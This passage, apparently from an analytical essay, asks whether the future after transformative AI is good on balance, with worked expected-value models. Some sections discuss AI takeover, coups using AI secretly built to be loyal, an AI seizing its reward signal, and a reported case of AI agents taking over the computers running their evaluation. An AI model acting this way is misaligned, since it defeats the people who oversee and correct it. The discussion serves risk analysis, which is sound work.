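| Value has a ceiling, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than nothing | Likely |
| Value is linear, and bads don't weigh much more | Uncertain, and unlikely if the view combines badly with others | Unlikely |
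| Value is linear, and bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

"Likely" seems too generous for views that count goods and bads separately. On these views, putting even one star system to bad use could halve the value of a vast civilisation, so society would have to prevent almost every other serious harm as well as threats.

Concentrated power is another obstacle, because a small group of rulers may include nobody with the right view. The group might also include an unusually large proportion of such people, so their average share of power could be the same, but OscarD argues that concentration would still lower the expected value. Suppose 10% of people hold the right view, and trade lets a group with 10% of the power achieve 30% of the feasible value. Sharing power then achieves 30% of the feasible value in expectation. A single ruler picked at random has only a 10% chance of holding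 the right view, so the expected value falls to 10%. MacAskill agreed that this was the argument he had in mind.

If there are no gains from trade, people with 10% of the power achieve only 10% of the value, so sharing power loses the advantage that trade would give it. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill adds that a single decision-maker could be better if value is a product of several factors. Suppose two decisions both have to go right, and 10% of people would get both right while everyone else would get both wrong. A ruler chosen at random has a 10% chance of getting both right, but if two people chosen at random each make one decision, the chance is only 1%.

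MacAskill feels torn about this, since he shares the usual preference for decentralised, liberal government. The example also makes autocracy look too good, because people who seek power probably have worse values than average and the calculation leaves out rulers who would make the future worse than nothing.

In a democracy, a majority could ban what a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to bans on MDMA and psychedelics, drugs that someone who values only pleasure might consider among the best things money can buy. Voters may also choose policies to show loyalty to their group and pay little attention to the results.

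### Deals that everyone pays for

If two groups have equal resources and linear values, sharing can at most double what each achieves. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a kind of deal without this limit, based on moral public goods. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming.

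Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each person values a galaxy full of copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy full of flourishing civilisations, and doesn't care about copies of anyone else. If they act alone, each fills their galaxy with copies, which we can count as a value of 1 to that person. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each of the million galaxies is worth a thousandth as much to every person, for a total value of 1,000 per person. The deal benefits them as long as more than a thousand people take part.

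The table uses the earlier example of ten billion people who value a dollar spent on copies of themselves five billion times as much as a dollar spent on a shared good. It adds two other ways of deciding how to spend the same $100 trillion.

| Who decides | Basic comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
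| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each person who gives up a dollar gets ten billion dollars of spending on the shared good. They value that spending twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. Even very selfish people could therefore fund a good future if they all cared slightly about the same good thing.

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove the temptation to let others pay, but a single refusal would void it. If each of a million people had a 99.9999% chance of signing, there would be a 63% chance that at least one refused. If the contract needed only 90% of them, most people could expect it to succeed or fail whether or not they signed. Some might alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours governments that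 can tax people to pay for shared goods, with power spread widely among voters.

Another proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, needs no contract. It assumes that the universe, or a larger multiverse, contains many decision-makers who reason alike but can never communicate. Someone who chooses the shared good gains evidence that the others will choose it too, so even a dictator might have a reason to choose it. The proposal depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and its proponents at Forethought disagree about how large the benefit would be.

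The case for spreading power also depends on people's preferences. If they spend a fixed share of their income on moral aims regardless of the price, as they seem to do today, coordination changes nothing. If everyone insists on satisfying certain personal wants first, a single ruler may have more left over for shared goods than billions of people would.

People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group than the whole world. Someone who values their nation's good 100 times as much as the world's would gain ten times as much from a deal with a billion compatriots as from one with ten billion people worldwide. Even a worldwide deal might spend resources on happy humans when other kinds of mind could flourish more with the same resources.

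### How much optimism the two routes justify

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider widespread agreement on the right view unlikely. They think the most likely route to a near-best future is for some people to reach the right view and trade with the rest. They don't give separate probabilities for the two routes. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of the best feasible value. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of these arguments, then lowered it slightly, to 5–10%, after further analysis. With his illustrative 80% chance of Surviving, the overall expected value would be 4–8%.

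MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in their summary that this estimate leaves out risks of extreme suffering on a vast scale. This is a large omission, because a 1% chance of a future ten times as bad as the best one is good would subtract 0.1 from the estimate, enough to cancel even the top of the range.

A low percentage doesn't mean that life would be bleak, as a reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out.

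*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* is more sceptical. It argues that trade matters only if a minority has both the right views and significant power, and that this combination may be unlikely. It takes the essay to show that nobody can tell whether the future will be good at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on as few as one person in a million having the right views, or about 8,000 people today. This group could do well if the right view required only one galaxy. But if value is linear and everyone else wants every galaxy too, the group might be left with about a millionth of the feasible value, and the objection succeeds.

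### How early lock-in would interfere

Reflection takes time, and a society may lock in a wrong view before it finds the right one. Suppose a society has a 0.1% chance each year of settling on the right view and a 1% chance of locking in a wrong one. The right view then has about a 9% chance of coming first. If AI advisers raised the yearly chance of settling on the right view to 10%, its chance of coming first would rise to about 91%. But AI could also make lock-in easier. If the yearly chance of locking in a wrong view rose to 10% as well, the two outcomes would be equally likely.

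Later generations might also agree on the right moral view too late to act on it, for example because their ancestors had already given away the distant galaxies or built AI police to enforce older rules. On some views that count goods and bads separately, early atrocities could permanently lower the best value anyone could still achieve, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this matters much in practice.

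Bargaining can start sooner, because groups can sign contracts for galaxies that nobody has reached. But the terms would depend on who had power at the time. Digital minds that did not yet exist would have no say, and a group that signed before it had finished reflecting might discover that it had traded away what mattered most.

Waiting has a downside too, because people who would settle for a comfortable life today may start to want galaxies once they are extremely rich. Forethought also notes that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection. People might therefore be more willing to accept a fair decision process now than once they know whom it favours.

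In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's earlier summary, Shulman argues that much of the value at stake lies in preventing disruptions, such as a permanent dictatorship run on one person's whims, to a future that would otherwise have become excellent. If reflection and bargaining would have led to a future worth 0.9, a dictatorship worth 0.01 loses 0.89, compared with a loss of only 0.01 if they would have led to a future worth 0.02. People should therefore worry more about early lock-in the more they trust reflection and bargaining to lead to a good future.

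## How lasting bad outcomes could come about

Reflection and bargaining can improve the future only if nothing terrible becomes permanent first. How much a lasting bad outcome lowers the expected value depends on whether it would be worthless or worse than nothing. Suppose the future would otherwise be worth 0.1, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. A 10% chance of a permanent but worthless society lowers the expected value to 0.09. A 10% chance of a permanent society worth −1 lowers it to −0.01.

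### Harm as a by-product

Factory farming is the usual precedent for large-scale harm that hardly anyone wants. People buy meat because it is tasty and cheap, and producing it cheaply means that tens of billions of animals a year live short, miserable lives. Anthis notes that factory farming is a recent invention, so good intentions may have less influence on what happens as technology advances.

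Digital minds could be the next victims. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes "suffering subroutines", parts of useful programs that resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer. A civilisation might also simulate evolution on many planets to learn what aliens are like, and most of the simulated animals might die in pain soon after birth. Anthis expects many future minds to be small, strange and politically powerless. Bargaining would not protect them if they had nothing to offer.

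The amount of suffering could be enormous because life on a planet uses so little of its star's energy. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If a civilisation used all of the Sun's light for computing, and caused a millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as life on Earth does, there would be about 2,000 times as much suffering as there is on Earth now.

The best reply is that people who design minds can leave suffering out. Chickens could feel pain long before anyone farmed them, but a company building a digital worker could choose not to give it that capacity. Anthis lists this as a reason for optimism, though it depends on how useful suffering turns out to be. *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* adds that future decision-makers are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad, so few would object to removing suffering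 once doing so took few resources. Decision-makers would still have to notice the suffering and care about it, and *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that AI systems faithful to today's values could make current indifference permanent.

A society that harms minds by accident could still be good on balance if happy minds were common enough. But if happy minds use 1% of resources and nearly everything else does neither good nor harm, suffering minds that count four times as much would cancel out the good by using only 0.25%. Because this doesn't require anyone to be cruel, it may be the most likely way for a well-meaning society to be bad on balance.

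### Concentrated power

AI could help a tiny group take over a country. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson describes three ways. Leaders could openly make AI soldiers and officials loyal to themselves alone, someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that others then adopt, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. He estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. He also told 80,000 Hours that military coups have been common when people could get away with them.

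Pessimists expect the people who seize power to be worse than average. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that people willing to take over are more likely than others to have such traits.

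Starting from the worst catastrophes turns up the worst dictators, so this evidence is a poor guide to how cruel a typical dictator is. AI might also change who succeeds in seizing power, because a coup that relies on AI may require more technical skill and less of the ruthlessness that politicians need to defeat their rivals.

Cruelty would also have to grow with the ruler's resources to make the whole future worse than nothing. Torturing a hundred thousand enemies forever would be monstrous but would use almost none of a galaxy's resources. A dictator who wanted to create and punish as many unbelievers as possible could use all of the galaxy's resources. If that dictator spent even 1% of resources on suffering ten times as bad as happiness is good, and the rest on things of no value, the future would be worth −0.1, on a scale where spending all resources on happiness is worth 1.

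Most dictators would probably want security, luxury and admiration, and their subjects might live tolerable lives. Tomasik (2017) imagines the US military nationalising AGI to keep the United States a superpower, leaving the rest of the world with little freedom and few resources, though he doesn't consider this very likely. Such an outcome would waste most of the future's potential, but it would not necessarily be worse than nothing. The small share of rulers with an unlimited appetite for cruelty or domination accounts for most of the danger of a future worse than nothing.

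### Competition that rewards expansion

Competition can produce a bad future that nobody chose. Assadi gives the spread of farming as an example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, this made nearly everyone a farmer.

Digital minds that could copy and modify themselves might evolve in a similar way, but much faster. Assadi suggests that they might come to enjoy their work more, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. In an extreme case, they might lose consciousness, as in Bostrom's example of a desired dystopia. In space, settlers who used all their resources to copy themselves and claim territory might crowd out settlers with other goals.

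Competition may look weaker today than it will be in the long run. Incomes are far above subsistence, so people can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage, and technology changes too quickly for one way of life to drive out the rest. Both conditions could end when growth reaches physical limits. If total wealth stopped growing when the average person had a thousand times what they needed to survive, ten doublings of the population would return the average person to subsistence. Digital minds that doubled their numbers every month would get there in ten months.

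Assadi calculates a minimum chance of such an evolutionary future on the assumption that only a world government, strong coordination among several powers or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent it:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50% give a lower bound of 21%. A 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first lowers the bound to about 17%. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers, but argues that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility.

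That may require less confidence than it seems to. Someone who thinks each protection has an 80% chance of appearing if the others fail gets a lower bound of only 0.8%. But the protection also has to last. Assadi notes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life.

Coordination without a central authority has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Rival powers might do something similar by jointly building robots to enforce their treaties, but they would have to trust the robots' software. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to hide cheating in innocent-looking code for nuclear inspections. The winning program could make an object with very little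 fissile material pass as a warhead.

Defence could protect unusual ways of life without any agreement. Some Andaman islanders kept hunting and gathering because farmers couldn't reach them, and easily defended star systems might offer similar protection. People with uncompetitive values could compete hard until they were safe, then live as they wished. A world government would be the most direct remedy, but Assadi warns that it would increase the risk of global tyranny.

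Assadi leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be, noting that competition also shaped today's world, which contains much good. In the comments on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, one participant doubted that AIs in such a struggle would feel anything, since an intelligent agent can protect itself without pleasure or pain. Another thought it plausible that many of them would matter morally. The result would be worthless if they felt nothing, but if they were conscious it could be good or terrible, depending on whether joy or fear made them better competitors. An evolutionary future is therefore unlikely to be near-best, but the argument is not a strong reason to expect it to be worse than nothing.

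### AI takeover

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a US president trying to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance would be roughly even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the actual chance was much lower, but thought it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government responses.

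Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September a member of OpenAI's board had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He called those figures personal judgements and said in a lecture that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events from which to calculate the risk.

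His concern rests partly on the speed of progress. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, in which the share AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years. He also pointed to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thought this closely resembled how a takeover attempt would unfold, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to gain complete control.

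Christiano calls an AI takeover terrible because many people might well die and humanity would lose control of its own future. Those are strong reasons to prevent one, but they don't determine how good the following millions of years would be. MacAskill expects the AIs to build a civilisation of their own, so he argues in his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence that calling the takeover bad in the long run means judging that civilisation worse than the one humans would have built. If the human future is worth h and the AI future is worth a, the takeover reduces the future's value by h − a. With h at 0.1, the loss is 0.1 if the AI civilisation is worthless, 0.2 if it is worth −0.1, and zero if it is also worth 0.1.

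MacAskill uses this to challenge people who think nobody can predict which human futures would be better. If they are confident that AI rule would be worse than human rule, he sees no strong reason for them to refuse to compare human futures, such as one under American dominance and one under Chinese dominance. They could answer that human-led futures resemble each other far more than they resemble AI-led ones, but he argues that human-led futures also vary dramatically in value.

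People who think an AI civilisation would be worthless usually argue that its goals would be alien, as with an AI that fills space with paperclips. Tomasik replies that even this AI would need scientists, engineers and factory managers, and that some of the minds it created for those jobs might be conscious. He adds that it might experiment on creatures that can suffer. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) likewise warns that outcomes in which humans go extinct could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain. By contrast, *A reflection on the posts I have written* expresses hope for a world in which humans and AIs cooperate as "moral peers". If AIs can have good lives, the loss of human control doesn't by itself make the future worthless.

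A human dictator could be better or worse than AI rulers. *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that an AI is more likely than a human to have values so alien that it does nothing worthwhile, but less likely to be vengeful or sadistic. An AI takeover would also be evidence that developers had failed to align the AI. But they might have partly succeeded, by giving it good values without making it unwilling to seize power.

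Suppose a future ruled by an AI is worth 0, and one ruled by a human is worth 0.1, or −1 if the human is malevolent. AI rule is then better if the human has more than about a 9% chance of being malevolent. One reader recalled in the essay's comments that several people had already concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. An AI takeover seems more likely to produce a future with almost no value than one with very negative value, but this depends heavily on the AI's goals and whether the minds it creates can suffer.

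### AI that nearly has the intended values

Partial success at alignment could be worse than complete failure. An AI with no interest in people might build few minds like ours, while one that cared about people in a slightly wrong way might fill space with such minds. Tomasik gives two examples of such a "near miss" on his website, Reducing Suffering.

In one scenario, an AI has a perfect description V of what humans value, but an error reverses its sign. The AI then maximises −V and creates the worst outcome it can. An aide made a similar mistake during the 2016 US presidential campaign when he called a fraudulent email "legitimate" instead of "illegitimate". Reversing the meaning helped hackers into an account, whereas a garbled reply would have done no harm.

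In Tomasik's other example, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but it misunderstands how they work and creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. This would be far less bad than the sign error, because the AI would not be trying to make anyone suffer.

Tomasik suggests that the risk of near misses rises and then falls as alignment improves. It is close to zero if developers make no attempt to give AI human values, and zero if they succeed perfectly. Near misses could make it dangerous to give an AI a strong concern about suffering. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering, and a sign error would produce that maximum, then giving an AI the goal of minimising suffering increases expected suffering whenever the chance of the error is above one in a million.

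People disagree about whether near misses are likely. In the comments on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, one participant expected that if humanity survives, the default outcome will be a near miss that causes great suffering. Another replied that failed alignment usually leaves a universe without people. For example, an AI trained to earn approval might seize control of its reward signal and no longer need people's approval. On this view, human survival would be a sign that alignment had succeeded.

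If a is the chance of full alignment and s is the chance that people survive under misaligned AI, the share of surviving futures with misaligned AI is

(1 − a)s / [a + (1 − a)s].

If full alignment has a 50% chance, and partly aligned AI has a 5% chance of keeping people alive, then AI is only partly aligned in about 5% of the scenarios where people survive. If those chances are 2% and 50%, the share is 96%. The disagreement therefore depends on how hard full alignment is and how often partly aligned AI would keep people alive. The participant who expected near misses thought that full alignment was extremely unlikely and that many forms of partial alignment would spare humanity.

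Even if most surviving futures involve near misses, few of them have to be hellish. An AI that protected people's health but ignored their freedom or their need for variety might create a future worth close to zero, especially if value is a product of several factors. Developers would probably notice a reversed goal in testing, though an error after release could be harder to catch. Tomasik himself is unsure whether near misses involve more suffering overall than other AI futures. An AI that mistakenly created anxious people might still prevent torture, while one with no human values might simulate torture whenever that was useful.

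The sign error matters to the expected value only if the worst future is extraordinarily bad. A one-in-a-million chance of a future worth −10 lowers the expected value by 0.00001, while the same chance of a future worth −10,000 lowers it by 0.01. Alignment work could also reduce suffering from other causes. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that superintelligent AI could help prevent astronomical suffering as well as cause it.

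### Gradual loss of human influence

Humans could also lose control gradually, without a coup or rebellion. If AIs make better decisions than people, companies and governments that rely on them will tend to outperform those that don't. Each decision to hand over a little more control might look sensible. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* adds that AI could make companies and political parties much better at manipulating people, so that what people buy and vote for would depend less on what they really want.

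*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AGI arrives soon, a likely outcome is that humanity survives and lives as well as its resources allow, perhaps quite comfortably, but AIs keep almost all of the reachable universe. The AIs would need to care about humanity only slightly, perhaps as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that was safe to leave alone and used few resources.

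For the same reason, the comparison with factory farming doesn't hold for humans. Farmed animals suffer because farmers get something from them, but mature superintelligent AIs would have no use for human labour or human bodies. The comparison could still hold for digital minds that the AIs might create to do useful work.

One commenter thought this balance was fragile, because AIs that cared a little less would let humanity die out and AIs that cared a little more would share power. Another compared leaving Earth its sunlight to a billionaire giving a stranger a couple of dollars, which billionaires generally don't do. A third replied that people do spend some money on endangered species and historical objects, and that a similar share of the AIs' resources would be enough to keep humanity alive. This makes survival plausible if the AIs learn some concern for humanity from human writing,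 but nobody knows whether that concern would last.

The word "disempowerment" can cover outcomes that differ greatly in value. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* objected that the word covers both an outcome they consider acceptable and likely and a much worse one they consider less likely. If value grows linearly with resources, nearly all of it depends on what the AIs do with the rest of the universe. If value has a ceiling that a small civilisation can nearly reach, a comfortable human remnant might count as a very good future, provided that the AIs caused little suffering elsewhere.

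### Tomasik's and Anthis's overall assessments

Tomasik gives about a 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. He counts only suffering, so the 70% includes futures with slightly more suffering and enormously more happiness. He has separately given a chance of slightly below 50% that colonisation would create more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them. He added that a few unlikely but extreme futures might determine the expected value, and that very good ones are plausibly more likely than very bad ones.

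His 70% estimate rests on the idea that most ways colonisation could reduce suffering have a counterpart that would increase it. For example, humans might rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found animals there, and humans might instead spread Earth's wildlife to planets that had none.

Tomasik also considers whether humans should settle space to stop less compassionate aliens from doing so. Suppose humane colonisation is worth −0.5, colonisation by aliens or uncontrolled AI is worth −1, and humane values have a 50% chance of losing control of Earth's colonisation. Settling space has an expected value of −0.75, so it is better than staying home only if the chance that aliens would otherwise arrive is above 75%. MacAskill's illustrative odds for another species or aliens replacing humanity come to 75%, the break-even point, so a small change in any of these guesses would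 change the answer.

In his 2017 essay, Tomasik guesses that a utopia is unlikely even if agents with some kind of human values stay in control. No society has ever been utopian, people who have enough to eat still bully and exploit each other, and those with the most power would shape any compromise. These are good reasons to doubt that the future will be close to the best possible, but weaker reasons to expect it to be worse than nothing, since many imperfect societies are still worth having.

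Anthis scores arguments for and against a good future and combines the scores in several ways. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often the different ways of combining the scores give each result, so they do not mean there is a 70% chance of a bad future. Many of the arguments overlap, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice, and Anthis urges great caution with all such estimates.

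His scores measure the strength of the evidence on each side and do not account for how long a good or bad society would last.

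## Combining the estimates and testing the result

A full estimate needs the value per year of each kind of society, the probability that it arises, and how long it would last. Nobody has good figures for any of these. The following example uses invented numbers to show which inputs the answer depends on.

### A worked estimate over a billion years

Suppose the world after transformative AI starts in one of four states. It has a 20% chance of being a good society worth +1 a year, a 50% chance of being a mediocre one worth +0.1, a 10% chance of being a bad one worth −1, and a 20% chance of being empty and worth 0. The mediocre society and the empty world last a billion years. The good and bad societies each either last the whole billion years or turn mediocre after 100 million.

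A good society that lasts averages +1 a year, and one that ends early averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. A bad society averages −1 if it lasts. If it ends early it averages only −0.01, because 900 million mediocre years nearly make up for 100 million bad ones. If good and bad societies both last, the average value of a year is

0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.15.

Over the whole period, that is worth as much as 150 million good years. The table gives the averages for all four cases, first with a bad year worth −1 and then −10. The last column gives the value of a bad year that would make the average zero.

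| Which societies last the full billion years | Average if a bad year is −1 | Average if a bad year is −10 | Break-even value of a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad | 0.15 | −0.75 | −2.5 |
| Only good | 0.249 | 0.159 | −25.9 |
| Neither | 0.087 | −0.003 | −9.7 |
| Only bad | −0.012 | −0.912 | −0.88 |

The good society is twice as likely to arise as the bad one in every row. But if only the bad society lasts, good years make up 2% of the expected total and bad years 10%, so the average is slightly negative. If a bad year is worth −10, the average is positive only when good societies last and bad ones don't.

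A forecaster who doesn't know which row is right can average them, weighting each by its probability. Let g be the chance that a good society would last if it arose, and b the same chance for a bad one. If a bad year is worth −1, the average is 0.087 + 0.162g − 0.099b. If a bad year is worth −10, it is −0.003 + 0.162g − 0.909b. In that case, even if good societies were certain to last, the average would be positive only if bad ones had less than about a 17.5% chance of lasting.

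The mediocre society deserves more attention than it usually gets. When only the bad society lasts, mediocre years make up 68% of the expected years, and raising their value from 0.1 to 0.12 would make the average positive. If mediocre years were worth −0.1, perhaps because of something like factory farming, the average would fall from 0.15 to 0.05 when good and bad societies both last, and from 0.087 to −0.067 when neither does.

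The averages also depend on the length of the period. Over 100 million years, the average is 0.15 in all four cases, since no society has had time to change. Over a trillion years, it falls to −0.03 if only the bad society lasts. Raising the chance of an empty world from 20% to 60%, and reducing the other chances in proportion, would halve every average without changing any signs.

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* describes a story common among people worried about AI, in which the first extremely powerful AI either kills everyone or brings about something close to utopia, with no outcomes in between. The essay instead predicts that AI will improve gradually and that the future will remain a compromise among many parties, partly because people may find it easy to trade with AIs.

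Replacing the 50% chance of a mediocre society with an extra 5% chance of a good one and an extra 45% chance of an empty world leaves the average at 0.15 if good and bad societies both last. If the bad society lasts but a good one doesn't, the change lowers the average from −0.012 to about −0.053. A mediocre society that lasts therefore provides some protection against the possibility that good ones won't last.

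### Published assessments and their inputs

*The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) concludes that efforts to prevent extinction have positive expected value, not that the future will be good. Some of these efforts, such as work against pandemics or nuclear war, also prevent disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing those disasters is about half the benefit of preventing extinction. Such work could therefore be worthwhile even if the future's expected value were close to zero.

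To estimate the value of the future itself, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine today's world spreading through space, with its people, farmed animals and wild animals. The expected value is positive if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Under the square-root rule, an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a thousandth of a person instead of a millionth, so huge numbers of suffering insects can outweigh happy people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in several of their other assumptions, and changing any one of these could reverse the sign again.

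Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on what future decision-makers will want. If those decision-makers share the values we would have after careful reflection, they will use many resources to create as much value as possible. If they are selfish or care about unrelated things, they will put most resources to uses that are neither good nor bad. Good futures would then contain more value than bad futures contain disvalue, even if most futures were not good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the expected value of settling space is positive on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

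This argument compares how different societies would use resources, not how long each would last. In the worked estimate, it is a reason to think that a typical bad year is much closer to 0 than to −1. If so, durable bad societies matter less, although a rare society that produced suffering on purpose could still matter a great deal.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also ask how much it helps that later generations could decide not to settle space if they found it would be bad. Their example combines two moral views, one focused on preventing bad things and one that also values creating good things, with two kinds of decision-maker, indifferent and good. With indifferent decision-makers, settling space is worth −100 on the first view and −5 on the second. With good decision-makers, it is worth −10 and +100. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good decision-makers would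 avoid the −10 by not settling space, but indifferent ones would settle it anyway, so the −100 remains and the average rises only to −1.25.

In a larger model, where the 90% confidence interval for the future's value runs from −0.9 to 0.9, the option to stay home adds only 0.07. A society's ability to reform itself offers limited reassurance for the same reason, because the societies that most need reform may be the least willing to attempt it.

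Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out the model behind MacAskill's estimates of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing. He considers a wide range of estimates reasonable. At one end, Surviving is 65% and Flourishing is 50%, which gives an expected value of 32.5% of that of the best feasible future. At the other, Surviving is 99% and Flourishing is 1%, which gives about 1%.

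The model is less informative about whether the future is better than nothing. Surviving covers every future whose value is more than 0.1 percentage points from zero, so a civilisation full of torture counts as having survived. Its negative value lowers Flourishing, but MacAskill assumes that Flourishing is positive overall. If the good society in the worked estimate is a best feasible one, Flourishing is 19% when good and bad societies both last, 31% when only good ones last, 11% when neither lasts, and −1.5% when only bad ones last.

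MacAskill also simplifies the model by dividing out the chance that civilisation survives later centuries, such as those of the next billion years. This doesn't affect comparisons between actions that leave that chance unchanged. But the expected value is 80% × 10% = 8% only if later survival is certain. If the chance of later survival were 50%, the expected value would be 4%.

The 80% chance of survival is also open to question. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* considers a 99% chance of extinction, which would make the expected value 0.1% if Flourishing stayed at 10%. Lowering the chance of survival shrinks the expected value but can't make it negative, so people who disagree about whether the future is good on balance are disagreeing about Flourishing.

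*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey on these questions, which asked 2,778 AI researchers how machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would affect humanity in the long run. Of these, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Many respondents took both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously, and nearly half of those who leaned optimistic gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

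These answers can't simply replace the probabilities in the worked estimate. Grace and colleagues gave human extinction as their example of an extremely bad outcome, so the 5% covers both extinction and terrible futures in which people survive. The question was only about humanity, not animals or digital minds, and didn't specify how long any outcome would last. The researchers answered in October 2023, before three years of very rapid progress in AI. Grace and colleagues also point out that AI experts are not necessarily good forecasters.

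### Common errors

The future can have a negative expected value even if good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. In the worked estimate, the same two-to-one odds in favour of a good society gave averages from 0.249 to −0.012, depending on which societies last.

People also multiply averages as if the factors were independent. MacAskill describes a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19%, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and a Flourishing of 1%. Multiplying the average chance of survival (80%) by the average Flourishing (10%) gives 8%. The correct expected value is higher, at 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.01, or about 9.6%, because the well-run world is also more likely to survive.

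Accounting for the same correlation raises the estimated value of the future but lowers the estimated value of preventing a catastrophe. A world that needed saving has a 95% chance of being the badly run one, so its expected Flourishing is only 1.9%.

The probability of a bad society can also be correlated with how long it would last. Suppose the world is equally likely to unite under one government or stay divided. A united world has a 19% chance of becoming a bad society that lasts. A divided world has a 1% chance of becoming a bad society, but it wouldn't last. The average chance of a bad society is 10%, and there is a 50% chance that the world is one where a bad society would last, so multiplying the two gives a 5% chance of a lasting bad society. The true chance is half of 19%, or 9.5%. Multiplying the averages underestimates it because unity makes a bad society both more likely and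 more durable.

Averaging over moral theories can also go wrong because the result depends on how value is compared across them. Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to two theories. On the first, a bad year is as bad as a good year is good, and on the second it is ten times as bad. If good and bad societies both last, the worked estimate is 0.15 on the first theory and −0.75 on the second, for an average of −0.30. This average assumes that a good year is worth 1 on both theories. If the forecaster instead assumes that a bad year is worth −1 on both, a good year is worth only 0.1 on the second theory. The second estimate then becomes −0.075, and the average becomes +0.0375.

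Changing only how the units are matched changes the sign of the average. As in the earlier example with three theories, the average depends on a convention, so it is more honest to give each theory's estimate separately.

Forecasters also tend to use their own current values as the standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people with many different moral outlooks already think the world is in the middle of a catastrophe, but for incompatible reasons. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to the loss of species, and many religious people to widespread disbelief. These groups would call different societies good, so each could estimate a 20% chance of a "good society" without noticing that the others meant something else.

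Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts has to start from their own values, but they can still ask what they would value after much more thought. Suppose a forecaster has a 50% chance of being wrong about what makes a society good, and that if they are wrong, the society they call good would be only mediocre. Its expected value then falls from 1 to 0.55 a year, and the average when good and bad societies both last falls from 0.15 to 0.06. The adjustment can also raise the average, because a society that looks bad today might be better than it seems.

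### Whether anyone can know if the future is good

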